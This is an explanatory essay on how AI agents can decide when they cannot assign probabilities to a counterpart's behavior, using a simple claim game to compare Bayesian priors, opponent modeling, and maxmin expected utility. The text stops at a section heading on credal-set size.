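# How AI agents should decide when they cannot assign probabilities to opponents' behavior

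## Why an agent may have no odds for what another agent will do

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what will result. An agent is anything that chooses among options to pursue a goal, such as a person, a firm, or an AI system that bargains on someone's behalf. On the standard account, the agent maximizes expected utility. It gives each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how good that outcome is. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then chooses the option with the largest sum. If utility is just money, a bet that pays 100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of 30.

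The procedure needs probabilities, which an agent can usually get for dice and house fires. They are harder to get when the outcome depends on a counterpart (the other agent in the interaction, whether rival or partner). An agent may be able to list every move an unfamiliar counterpart could make and still have no sound basis for saying how likely each one is.

### Risk and ambiguity

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, his term for uncertainty with numerical probabilities, from uncertainty without them. Economists now use "ambiguity" or "Knightian uncertainty" for situations where the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. Strategic ambiguity is ambiguity about what another decision maker will do.

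The distinction affects how people behave, though this was unclear for a long time because people who lack odds might act as though they had some. In 1954 the statistician L. J. Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms behaves exactly like someone who maximizes expected utility with definite probabilities. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, two simple choices in which many people don't behave this way.

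The first involves two urns of 100 balls each. Urn I holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds 50 of each. A person wins $100 by drawing the color they bet on. Most people do not care which color they bet on within either urn, but for both colors they would rather bet on Urn II than on Urn I. No probability for red in Urn I fits these preferences. Preferring Urn II for red requires the probability of red in Urn I to be below one half, and preferring it for black requires the same of black, but the two probabilities must add up to one.

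The other choice uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Ellsberg offered two pairs of bets.

| Bet | Wins $100 on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | exactly 1/3 |
| II | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | black or yellow | exactly 2/3 |

People very commonly prefer I to II and also IV to III. If *r*, *b* and *y* are the probabilities of the three colors, and $100 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, then preferring I to II means *r* > *b*. Preferring IV to III means *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, which simplifies to *b* > *r*. No probabilities satisfy both inequalities, whatever the size of the prize.

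The choices in the right-hand column of the table suggest that people take the bet whose odds they know in each pair. This preference for known odds over comparable unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg traced it to people's information, which may be scanty, unreliable or contradictory, rather than to any view about which color is likelier. In a description that later theorists adopted, he gave the person facing the three-color urn partial knowledge of the odds. They know that red has probability 1/3 and that black has some probability λ between 0 and 2/3, which leaves 2/3 − λ for yellow. Every such distribution is reasonable, and the person has no grounds for singling one out. Together these distributions form a credal set, which is the set of probability distributions an agent treats as possible and uses in place of a single distribution.

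Ellsberg's evidence was informal, since he mostly put the questions to colleagues, but the pattern has held up well. Bade (2007), in *Ambiguous Act Equilibria*, counts it among the best-established violations of expected utility theory. The pattern doesn't settle how an agent *ought* to choose. Some of the economists Ellsberg asked kept to the axioms, and Howard Raiffa thought those who violated them needed more training in them. Others violated the axioms and stuck to their choices after thinking it over, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him.

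An urn may be a less odd model of another agent than it looks, because somebody filled it. Ellsberg noted that a subject can always wonder whether the experimenter has rigged the urn, and how. He also included "the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent" in his list of things likely to appear ambiguous.

### The claim game

For example, suppose two agents have 100 units to divide. Each claims 30, 50 or 70 without seeing the other's claim. If the claims add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it claimed, and otherwise both get nothing. Each agent's utility is the number of units it receives. We will call this the claim game. It is a simplified version of the "Nash demand game" from economics, and *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) used it to study how norms of sharing arise. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first and the counterpart's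 second.

| Agent's claim | Counterpart claims 30 | Counterpart claims 50 | Counterpart claims 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |
| 50 | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| 70 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A claim of 30 always earns 30. A claim of 50 earns 50 unless the counterpart claims 70. A claim of 70 earns 70 only if the counterpart claims 30.

An agent cannot use dominance to choose a claim without odds here, because no claim dominates another. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in some. But each claim is the single best reply to some claim by the counterpart: 30 is best against 70, 50 against 50, and 70 against 30. So for each claim, there is a case where every other claim does worse.

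Knowing that the counterpart is rational does not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes how players act when all are rational, all believe that all are, and so on without end. They avoid every strategy that is strictly dominated (worse than some alternative whatever the others do), then every strategy that becomes strictly dominated once those are removed, until no more can be removed. In the claim game, no strategy is strictly dominated to begin with, so a perfectly rational counterpart may claim 30, 50 or 70, depending on what it expects.

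### Several equilibria and no agreed way to select one

Game theorists usually narrow the possibilities further with the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone. The claim game has three in which nobody randomizes: both players claim 50, or either one claims 70 and the other claims 30. An agent that knew which equilibrium it was in would know its counterpart's claim, but the payoffs don't determine which one that is. Various theories of equilibrium selection pick out one equilibrium as the most plausible, but Axtell and colleagues did not find them especially compelling, and such a theory helps an agent only if its counterpart follows the same one.

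Playing an equilibrium requires correct beliefs about what the other side will choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have long asked how players who move simultaneously would acquire those beliefs. One reply is that they come from history and culture, because people who grew up with a convention know what to expect of each other.

Axtell and colleagues simulated how such conventions form. Their artificial agents meet in random pairs and play the claim game. Each agent remembers what its last several opponents claimed, treats those frequencies as the odds for the next one, and makes the claim with the highest expected payoff, though it occasionally claims at random. In one run with 100 agents, a memory of ten encounters and a 20 percent rate of random choice, the population had settled on equal division after 80 periods. In a run from a different starting point,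 the agents were claiming either 70 or 30 by period 150, and hardly ever 50. As a result, they often made incompatible claims or left units unclaimed, and the average share was about a quarter of the total. When the agents also carried a visible but meaningless tag, some populations developed a norm under which one group regularly got more than the other.

Theory gives some support for expecting sensible agents to split evenly, because equal division is the most stable outcome of these models in the very long run. But a population can take a very long time to get there. With ten agents, a memory of 13 encounters and a 10 percent rate of random choice, it took over 100,000 periods on average to move from the quarrelsome state to equal division. These are toy agents, so the numbers should not be applied to real societies. Still, the simulations show that the same payoffs and the same style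 of reasoning can produce quite different habits, and an agent that meets a stranger may not know which habits the stranger has.

### No record of the counterpart's play

If records of an opponent's past behavior exist, an agent can use them to estimate odds. Bade gives the example of penalty kicks in professional soccer. Clubs track where each player has shot before, so a goalkeeper can reasonably treat the direction of the next kick as a lottery with known odds. A player who does not know her opponent has no such odds, and Bade expects ambiguity aversion to matter at least as much in such games as it does with urns.

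A few observations of another agent do not help much in assigning odds to its behavior. When Ellsberg supposed that people had already seen two or four balls from the unknown urn, evenly split between the colors, they were a little less reluctant to bet on it but still valued it well below the urn with known contents. An agent that has watched a counterpart make four claims is in about that position, or a worse one if the counterpart is learning, because its behavior can change between claims while the balls stay the same color. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, make this their central criticism of standard reinforcement learning, in which an AI system improves through trial and error. The method fits behavior to past data, but the other agents that produced the data are also learning and have since changed.

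### Counterparts that fit none of the agent's hypotheses

More data would make up for a missing record of the other agent's behavior, as long as that behavior doesn't change. It may not solve another problem, which concerns how a Bayesian agent learns.

Such an agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete account of how its surroundings might behave, and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a starting probability. After every observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to what just happened, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the truth is on the list with a positive prior, however small, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, and its total prediction error stays below a bound proportional to log(1/*w*), where *w* is the prior probability of the truth. Realizability is the condition that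 the true environment, including other agents, is among the agent's hypotheses. When it holds, game theorists say that the prior contains a "grain of truth".

If the true hypothesis is missing from the list, its probability is zero, and it stays zero because each update only multiplies it. The probability shifts instead to the wrong hypotheses that have predicted least badly. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an essay that introduces infra-Bayesianism (a theory of learning built on sets of distributions), illustrates this with coin flips. The learner assumes that the flips are independent, with some fixed bias, and begins with all biases equally likely. After *n* flips with *h* heads, it gives the next head a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the flips actually alternate between heads and tails, this probability approaches one half, which is right on average but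 misses the pattern.

Now suppose that the flips come in runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After 31 flips the learner has seen 21 heads and gives heads a probability of 22/33, or two thirds, on the next flip. The next 32 flips are all tails. After 1,023 flips it gives tails a probability of about two thirds, and the next 1,024 flips are all heads. The learner grows more confident that the coin has a fixed bias, which it does not, even as the runs that contradict its predictions get longer. The standard deviation of its belief about the bias falls from 0.08 after 31 flips to below 0.015 after 1,023.

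The same thing can happen in the claim game. Suppose a counterpart claims 50 and 70 in alternating runs, each twice as long as the last, and the agent learns by the formula above. Claiming 50 beats claiming 30 as long as the probability of a 70 is below 0.4, since 50 × 0.6 = 30. In the long run, the agent claims 30 through about the first two thirds of every run of 50s, when it could have got 50 by claiming 50. It then claims 50 through about the first ninth of every run of 70s and gets nothing.

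One might reply that a sensible designer would put doubling runs on the list. The trouble is that some counterparts resist being put on any list the agent could hold. An agent cannot fully specify a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent itself has. If a counterpart has a perfect model of the agent, then the agent cannot have a perfect model of the counterpart, because that model would contain a perfect model of the agent. Two agents of roughly equal complexity that try to model each other run into a loop, which Meulemans and colleagues spell out:

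1. Agent A holds a list of policies that B might follow, and B holds a list of policies that A might follow. (A policy is a full rule for what to do after any history of play.)
2. Each works out its own best policy given its list. Nothing guarantees that A's best policy is on B's list, or B's on A's.
3. Suppose B adds A's policy to its list. B now has different beliefs, so B's best policy may change to one that A has never considered.
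4. A adds the new policy, A's own best policy changes, and B's list is out of date again.

Agents cannot easily find these odds by simulating each other. If each runs the other's program to predict what it will do, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither ever finishes.

The loop would end if the list were rich enough to contain the best policies of agents who use that same list. For two decades the literature had only small examples of such lists and several impossibility results. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) then constructed a large one, which includes every policy that a computer can carry out. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrected and extended the result. Both papers rely on a "reflective oracle",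 an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the device. If a program asks the oracle what the program itself will do and then does the opposite, the oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, half the time each way.

So mutual prediction is possible in principle, but this is less help to an agent facing a stranger. The oracle is only limit-computable, so a program can produce guesses that approach the right answer but can never determine how close they are. Both players also have to use the same list and the same oracle. Finally, the guarantees apply to endless play, whereas the agent has to make its first claim now.

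Even a simple counterpart poses a problem if it reacts to the agent's policy and not just to its past moves. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples human drivers who anticipate how a self-driving car behaves and users who adapt to a recommendation system. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, put other agents' acts in the same category as "chance events, natural disasters and acts of God", but natural disasters do not form expectations about the people they affect.

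The essay on Bayesianism gives a sharper example. Omega, an excellent predictor, will ask Bob one of two yes-or-no questions, and Bob thinks yes and no are equally likely for each. He wins $1.10 if he bets correctly and loses $1 if he does not, so a bet looks worth 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05. But Omega knows the answers and how Bob will bet, and it picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would be right on both questions, which has probability 1/4, so he actually loses an average of 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10 = $0.475 a round. Whatever probabilities Bob assigns to Omega's choice of question, the bet will look profitable as long as he treats that choice as independent of his betting policy.

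If a counterpart in the claim game foresees the agent's claim and makes the best reply to it, an agent that always claims 30 will see a 70 every time. It will become certain, correctly, that the next claim will be 70, and it will keep claiming 30. If its policy were to claim 70, it would see 30s. The counterpart's claim therefore has no odds independent of the agent's own policy, and an agent that never varies its play will not discover this.

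How much this matters in practice is open to dispute. A reader of the essay objected that an agent can sometimes learn about a process without being able to simulate it. In the reader's example, one well-chosen query distinguishes two functions that are both infeasible to compute. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that a broad, learnable list of hypotheses containing an exact description of the real world still looks out of reach. That seems right, though a wrong model can be good enough, as it is for the alternating coin. But an agent often cannot tell beforehand whether it faces the alternating coin or the doubling one.

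### A version with partial knowledge

Total ignorance is rare. In a second version of the claim game, the agent has learned that its counterpart never claims 30, claims 70 with some probability *p* between 0.1 and 0.5, and otherwise claims 50. The agent has no reason to favor any value of *p* in that range over another, so its credal set contains every distribution from *p* = 0.1 to *p* = 0.5.

| Agent's claim | Expected payoff | Range over the credal set |
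|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 × (1 − *p*) | 25 to 45 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 |

The agent can now rule out claiming 70, because that claim earns nothing regardless of what the counterpart does. Which of the other two claims is better depends on whether *p* is below 0.4, and the agent cannot determine that from its information. Decision theorists have offered five main kinds of answer to how it should choose.

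Bayesians would have the agent settle on one best estimate of *p* and maximize expected utility with it. Advocates of caution would have it judge each claim by the credible value of *p* at which that claim does worst. Compromise rules give some weight to that worst case and some to an average or best estimate. Others hold that when the distributions in the credal set disagree about which claim is better, the agent should leave the claims unranked and treat either as permissible. A last approach is to look for changes to the game that help no matter what the counterpart does, such as safe Pareto improvements, which leave every party at least as well off as it would otherwise be.

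## The case for assigning probabilities anyway

Bayesians accept that an agent's best estimate of what a stranger will do may be poor. They argue for acting on it anyway because the agent has to claim something, and because choices that fit no set of probabilities have faults the agent itself would recognize.

### Savage's theorem

The main support for this view is Savage's theorem, which concerns an agent that ranks acts, each of which has some consequence in every state of the world. In the claim game, the acts are the agent's three possible claims, the states are the counterpart's claims, and the consequences are numbers of units. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, set out the axioms that matter most here:

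- P1: the agent can compare any two acts, and its ranking contains no cycles.
- P2: if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event fails to occur, the agent's preference between them does not depend on what those shared consequences are.
- P3: if the agent prefers one consequence to another, it still does when it will receive them only if some event occurs (unless it treats that event as impossible).

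Savage motivated P2 and P3 with what he called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is considering buying a property whose appeal depends partly on the next presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Savage knew of almost no other principle of decision "that finds such ready acceptance".

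The businessman example does not obviously lead to P2. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that the businessman compares two acts while P2 involves four, and they use a horse race instead. Someone who prefers $100 on Horse A to $100 on Horse B should also prefer a bet that pays on A or C to one that pays on B or C, because adding Horse C changes both bets in the same way. Baccelli and Hartmann narrow the gap by proving that, given P1, P2 is equivalent to a rule for reasoning case by case: if the possibilities are divided into separate events, and the agent prefers act *f* to act *g* within each event with everything outside that event held fixed, it must prefer *f* overall.

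Ellsberg's three-color urn has the same structure as the horse race. Bets III and IV are bets I and II with $100 added on yellow, so people who prefer I to II and IV to III violate P2.

An agent that satisfies P1 to P3 and three more technical axioms ranks acts by expected utility. The encyclopedia article *Savage's subjective expected utility model* explains that the agent's preferences then determine a single set of probabilities, and determine its utilities up to the choice of a zero and a unit. The axioms don't determine which probabilities the agent has, so it can satisfy them whether it expects most strangers to claim 70 or 50.

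### What inconsistent choices can cost

Ellsberg's bets also show how an agent can end up worse off by its own standards. Suppose someone holds bets II and III on the same draw. They prefer I to II and IV to III, so they pay $1 to make each swap. But II and III together pay $100 whatever color comes up, and so do I and IV, so the person has spent $2 without changing their total payoff from the bets.

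Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti made a similar point with betting prices in the 1920s. In the version Pawitan and Lee describe, John names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if some event occurs, and Patrick then decides whether John must buy the ticket or sell it at that price. If John thinks the event has a probability of 0.25, any price other than $25 exposes him to an expected loss. Ramsey and de Finetti proved that such prices are safe from a guaranteed loss if and only if they obey the rules of probability. Suppose an agent in the claim game prices tickets worth 100 at 40 for "the counterpart claims 70", 40 for "claims 50" and 30 for "claims 30". Someone can sell the agent all three for 110, and exactly one will pay 100, so the agent is certain to lose 10.

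These arguments are weaker against an agent that knows it has no precise odds. Pawitan and Lee note that John must have an exact price in mind and must be equally willing to buy or sell at it. An agent whose credal set puts the probability of a 70 between 0.1 and 0.5 can offer to buy the ticket for up to 10 and sell it for at least 50, and nobody can use those prices to force it into a sure loss. Likewise, the owner of bets II and III can value them as a package and decline to swap.

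The cost is that such an agent passes up good bets. Nate Soares, who writes online as So8res, describes a friend, "Sir Percy", who thinks the probability of heads on a certain coin lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet wins 60 cents on heads and loses 50 on tails, and another does the reverse. Sir Percy judges each bet by the credible probability at which it does worst, which gives 0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 50 = −6 cents, and refuses both. Yet the two together pay 10 cents for certain, and he would gladly take them as a pair. Soares's answer is that opportunities often come singly and then pass. (The philosopher Adam Elga has built a general argument against imprecise probabilities on bets like these.)

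It is also unclear how much an axiom system can establish. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the agent's problem to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. Sometimes the analogy is convincing, and sometimes other arguments are better. The analogy seems weakest when the uncertainty comes from another agent with its own plans, so Bayesians need to explain how to assign probabilities to that agent's behavior.

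### Modeling an unfamiliar counterpart

Their most developed account is adversarial risk analysis, which Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) survey in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*. It advises one side only and does not assume that the two sides know each other's beliefs. In their example, Daphne and Apollo submit sealed bids for a rare book. Daphne may be unsure of the book's condition, of how much Apollo values it and what he believes, and of how he reasons. He might look for an equilibrium, for instance, or just bid some fraction of what the book is worth to him. She then proceeds as follows:

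1. She puts probability distributions on Apollo's utilities and beliefs.
2. She draws one set of utilities and beliefs at random and works out what an Apollo like that would bid.
3. She repeats this many times and treats the frequencies of the resulting bids as the odds.
4. She makes the bid with the highest expected utility against those odds.

Step 2 can require estimating what Apollo thinks Daphne will do, which may depend on what he thinks she expects him to do. Level-*k* thinking is a common way to handle this. A level-0 player does not reason strategically, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, and a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1. Experiments suggest that people rarely go beyond level 2. An analyst who is unsure how the opponent reasons can assign a probability to each of several possibilities. Banks and colleagues give the example of 1/3 each for an equilibrium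 player, a level-0 player and a level-1 player.

To apply that mixture to the original claim game, we assume that the level-0 player claims at random and the equilibrium player claims an equal split. The level-1 player claims 50, which is the best reply to random claims.

| Kind of counterpart | Claims 30 | Claims 50 | Claims 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (level 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| One-step reasoner (level 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
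| Equilibrium player | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/9 | 7/9 | 1/9 |

With these probabilities, a claim of 50 has an expected value of 50 × 8/9 = 44.4, compared with 30 for a claim of 30 and 7.8 for a claim of 70, so the agent should claim 50.

The method lets the agent use what it knows about how people and machines tend to reason. Banks and colleagues complain that standard game theory often produces pessimistic and expensive plans because it assumes that an opponent will do the most damaging thing possible, although many opponents are neither that ruthless nor that calculating. The method also never recommends a dominated option, as long as the agent assigns a positive probability to every action the opponent could take.

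### How much depends on the prior

If the agent feels unable to say even what kinds of reasoner it might face, it might put a prior directly on the counterpart's claims. Two such priors are a uniform one and one that gives probability 1/2 to a claim of 70 and 1/4 to each of the other two.

| Agent's claim | Expected payoff, uniform prior | Expected payoff, half on 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
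| 50 | 33.3 | 25 |
| 70 | 23.3 | 17.5 |

The agent should claim 50 under the uniform prior and 30 under the other. Only the prior differs between the two columns, and an agent facing a complete stranger has no evidence for either one. This is the main objection to the Bayesian approach. Savage's theorem does not resolve it, since both priors satisfy the axioms.

The uniform prior isn't neutral either, because it depends on what the agent spreads its belief over. The agent gives a claim of 70 a probability of 1/3 if it spreads its belief evenly over the three claims, but 1/9 if it spreads it evenly over the three kinds of reasoner. Modeling the counterpart in more depth still requires a guess, but about something else. If the equilibrium player in the mixture goes for the equilibrium in which it gets 70, the probability of a 70 rises to 4/9. A claim of 50 is then worth only 27.8, so the agent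 should claim 30 instead.

One of several Bayesian replies is sensitivity analysis, which checks how far the prior can move before the choice changes. Here the choice changes when *p*, the probability of a 70, passes 0.4, so the agent only has to decide whether *p* is above or below 0.4. In the mixture above, the agent should switch to 30 only if it is at least about 87 percent sure that the equilibrium player wants the 70. Sensitivity analysis helps less in the partial-knowledge version of the game, where the credible values of *p* lie on both sides of 0.4, so there it can only confirm that the choice depends on the prior.

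Another reply is to assign probabilities to the possible values of *p*. A claim of 50 has an expected payoff of 50 × (1 − *p*), so for a single choice only the average of *p* matters. If the agent treats every value from 0.1 to 0.5 as equally likely, the average is 0.3, a claim of 50 is worth 35, and the agent should claim 50. If it gives more weight to the upper end and the average is 0.45, the same claim is worth 27.5, and the agent should claim 30 instead. The choice therefore still depends on a guess, now about how likely each value of *p* is.

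The most substantial reply is that priors over priors affect learning. The usual tool is a Dirichlet prior, which works like a set of imaginary past observations. An agent that starts with two imaginary claims of 70, one of 50 and one of 30 assigns a probability of 2/4 to the counterpart claiming 70. If the counterpart then claims 50 twice, that probability falls to 2/6 and the agent raises its own claim to 50. An agent that starts with twenty imaginary 70s, ten 50s and ten 30s has the same initial probabilities but needs to see eleven 50s in a row before it raises its claim.

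*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that in simple games like this one, such a model approaches the opponent's true odds as observations accumulate, as long as those odds stay fixed. Hidden information makes the task considerably harder, because a player who never sees the opponent's cards cannot just count what the opponent did with each hand. The more recent analysis in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) covers two-player games and also assumes that the opponent's strategy does not change.

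An agent can also learn how its opponent reasons. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a convoy commander who crosses a grid of 36 intersections while an insurgent leader reduces the payoff at a neighboring intersection by 30 percent. He may target the most valuable intersection, or he may target the second-best because he expects her to avoid the best. The commander starts with a uniform prior over the probability that he is the simpler type. Whenever a payoff is lower than she expected, she updates toward the type more likely to have cut it. She learns slowly if her payoff estimates are wrong or her prior on the opponent is weak. If the insurgent follows neither plan, realizability fails and more data will not help.

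None of this helps the agent choose its first claim against a stranger. A Bayesian would say that no other method helps either, because any claim the agent makes is in effect a bet on how the stranger will behave.

### Whether ambiguity aversion is a bias

Soares takes this view and concludes that human ambiguity aversion is a bias. Soares argues that much of what looks like ambiguity aversion is instead a dislike of losing money and suspicion of anyone who offers a bet. If a bookie offers even odds on a tennis player you know nothing about, the offer itself is evidence that the player is the weaker one, so an ordinary Bayesian would refuse the bet too.

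The final post in the series, *Knightian Uncertainty: A Rejection of the MMEU Rule*, argues against maxmin expected utility, the rule that picks the option whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. Soares argues that caution belongs in the utilities. Someone who dreads losing $898 should give that loss a very low utility, and maximizing expected utility will then lead them to avoid it without a new rule. A Bayesian becomes defensive after learning that the world is hostile, whereas a maxmin agent stays defensive even when the evidence shows that it doesn't need to. In the extreme case, a maxmin agent whose credal set runs from 0 to 1 on who won a finished tennis match would refuse to bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one.

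Soares also denies that maxmin makes a player cautious. In his Game of Drawers, a player faces one of two boxes without knowing which and must open drawer A or drawer B. Drawer B wins $2 or $10. In the worse box, drawer A loses $1,000 with probability 0.99 but otherwise wins a prize so large that drawer A has a higher expected value than drawer B. The maxmin player assumes that it has the worse box, so it opens drawer A.

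This last example proves less than it seems to. If losing $1,000 is as bad as most people feel it is, the maxmin player can include that in its utilities, as Soares advises the Bayesian to do, and it will then open drawer B. The example does show that maxmin protects only against unknown odds, not against bad luck when the odds are known. The points about suspicion and evidence are harder to answer.

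The suspicion explanation is that the experimenter in Ellsberg's setup knows, or could know, what is in the urn, and it is usually wise to avoid betting against someone better informed. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued on theoretical grounds that Ellsberg-style choices are misapplied rules of thumb. In *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, Chen (2024) later tested the suspicion explanation experimentally by having participants generate the uncertainty for one another, so that nobody knew the odds.

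In the first experiment, 418 people in 16 sessions in Zurich each sent the others one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley. They then put a value on four bets that paid €4. Two were on a fair coin, and two were on which symbol most of the other participants had sent. Each person received for free the bet they had valued highest. In 14 of the 16 sessions, the symbol bets were more popular than the fair-coin bets.

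In the second experiment, participants chose a bet and were paid if it won. The fair coin was the same, but the alternative was now a draw from an urn with one ball for each other participant, marked with the symbol that person had sent. Chen's appendix reports five sessions with 146 people. About 60 percent of them bet on the urn, with sessions ranging from 50 to 68 percent. Choosing at random among the four bets would have put 50 percent on the urn.

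Chen concludes that very few people, if any, are ambiguity averse to an economically meaningful extent. The data don't support a claim that strong. About 40 percent still bet on the coin. In every paid session, one symbol also had a share of 57 to 70 percent, so anyone who guessed the more common symbol had better odds than the coin offered. Chen grants that those better odds could have outweighed a small aversion. Earlier results are mixed. Chen cites a 2020 experiment in which fellow participants filled the urn and the aversion was absent, and a 2015 experiment in which a haphazard mechanical device filled it and most people were as averse as usual. Chen's own experiment does support a narrower conclusion, that the usual aversion depends a good deal on whether someone else might know the odds.

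### Counterparts that know their own plans

In a game, another player usually knows something the agent does not. In the claim game, for example, the counterpart knows what it intends to claim. Chen removed this asymmetry. If people avoid unknown odds because they have learned not to bet against someone better informed, the habit is quite sensible when facing a rival, though misplaced when betting on a randomly filled urn.

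A reader of Soares's final post gave the example of a coin that I flip and look at without telling you the result. You may rightly believe that heads has probability 1/2, but you should not offer to take either side of a bet on it, because I would choose the side I know will win. A Bayesian can account for this by treating an opponent's behavior as evidence and updating on any offer the opponent makes, so suspicion fits inside the Bayesian framework. But the agent in the claim game gets no offer to learn from before it moves, and it cannot decline to play.

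Over repeated rounds, a counterpart that understands how the agent learns can exploit it. Suppose the agent starts with one imaginary observation of each claim, which is the uniform prior, and claims 50. The counterpart claims 70, and both get nothing. The agent now assigns a probability of 2/4 to a claim of 70 and 1/4 to each of the other two claims. These probabilities match the other prior in the comparison above, so the agent claims 30 from the next round on. Compared with equal division, a counterpart that claims 70 every time loses 50 units in the first round and gains 20 in each later round. After four rounds it has 210 units instead of 200, and the agent has 90.

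A more sophisticated Bayesian would include this kind of counterpart among its hypotheses, along with a stubborn kind that claims 70 whatever happens. It would then consider holding out at 50, because a counterpart that claims 70 only as an investment might give up. Both kinds claim 70 for as long as the agent gives in, so the agent can tell them apart only by holding out. In every round that the counterpart keeps claiming 70, the agent forgoes the 30 units it would have received by giving in. Whether holding out is worth trying, and for how long, depends on the probability the agent gave each kind at the start.

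## Planning for the worst credible counterpart

Whether a Bayesian agent holds out for 50 depends on probabilities for which it has little or no evidence. An agent can avoid choosing those probabilities by valuing each claim under the worst odds it considers credible, then making the claim with the highest value. This is the maxmin expected utility rule that Soares attacked. The rule has its own axioms, and since 2020 it has also been the basis for a theory of learning.

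### The rule and its axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule its standard form, and a journal published the paper in 1989. The agent has a utility function *u* and a credal set *C*. It gives each act *f* the value

*V*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of Σ *P*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)),

where the sum runs over the states *s*, and it chooses the act with the highest value. In words, it works out the expected utility of the act under every distribution in the set and keeps the lowest figure.

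The rule reproduces the usual choices in Ellsberg's three-color problem, where red has probability 1/3 and black has anything from 0 to 2/3. If winning has utility 1, the worst-case values of bets I to IV are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so the agent prefers I to II and IV to III. The rule also reproduces the usual preference for the known urn in the two-urn problem. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, supposes that the share of red balls in the unknown urn is within *t* of one half. A $100 bet on either color is then worth $100 × (1/2 − *t*). With *t* = 0.1, the agent would pay up to $40 for it, compared with $50 for a bet on the known urn.

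Savage's axioms rule out these choices, so the maxmin rule needs different ones. Gilboa and Schmeidler let the consequence of an act be a lottery with known odds, which makes it possible to mix acts. A half-and-half mixture of *f* and *g* gives, in each state, a 50 percent chance of what *f* gives there and a 50 percent chance of what *g* gives there. They then assume the following:

- Weak order: this is Savage's P1, a complete ranking without cycles.
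- Certainty-independence: if the agent prefers *f* to *g*, it still does after mixing both, in the same proportions, with an act that gives the same thing in every state.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h*, some mixture of *f* and *h* is better than *g* and some other mixture of them is worse. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it decides everything.
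- Monotonicity: if *f* gives something at least as good as *g* in every state, the agent likes *f* at least as much.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.
- Non-degeneracy: the agent is not indifferent between all acts.

Most of these axioms are standard. The exceptions, certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion, both concern hedging. Under the usual independence axiom, the counterpart of Savage's P2 in this setting, someone who prefers *f* to *g* must still prefer *f* when both are mixed in the same way with any third act. Suppose someone is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn. If a fair coin decides which bet they hold, they win with probability one half, whatever the urn contains. Under the usual axiom, this mixture can be worth no more than either bet alone,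 so removing the ambiguity has no value. Uncertainty aversion allows the mixture to be worth more. Mixing with an act that gives the same result in every state cannot hedge anything, so certainty-independence keeps the usual requirement only for mixtures with such acts.

Hedging also explains why P2 fails in the three-color problem. Adding $100 on yellow to a bet on black fixes the chance of winning at 2/3, but adding it to a bet on red makes a known chance unknown. The shared consequence therefore affects the two bets differently, which violates P2.

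Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent satisfies the first five axioms if and only if it follows the maxmin rule for some utility function and some credal set. Adding the sixth makes the set unique, provided it is closed and convex. Convexity means that the set contains every mixture of its members, which doesn't affect the agent's choices because mixtures never lower the worst case. Like Savage's axioms, these don't determine what the agent should believe. They allow a credal set that contains a single distribution, which makes the agent an ordinary Bayesian, or one that contains every possible distribution.

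### How the size of the credal set decides the claim

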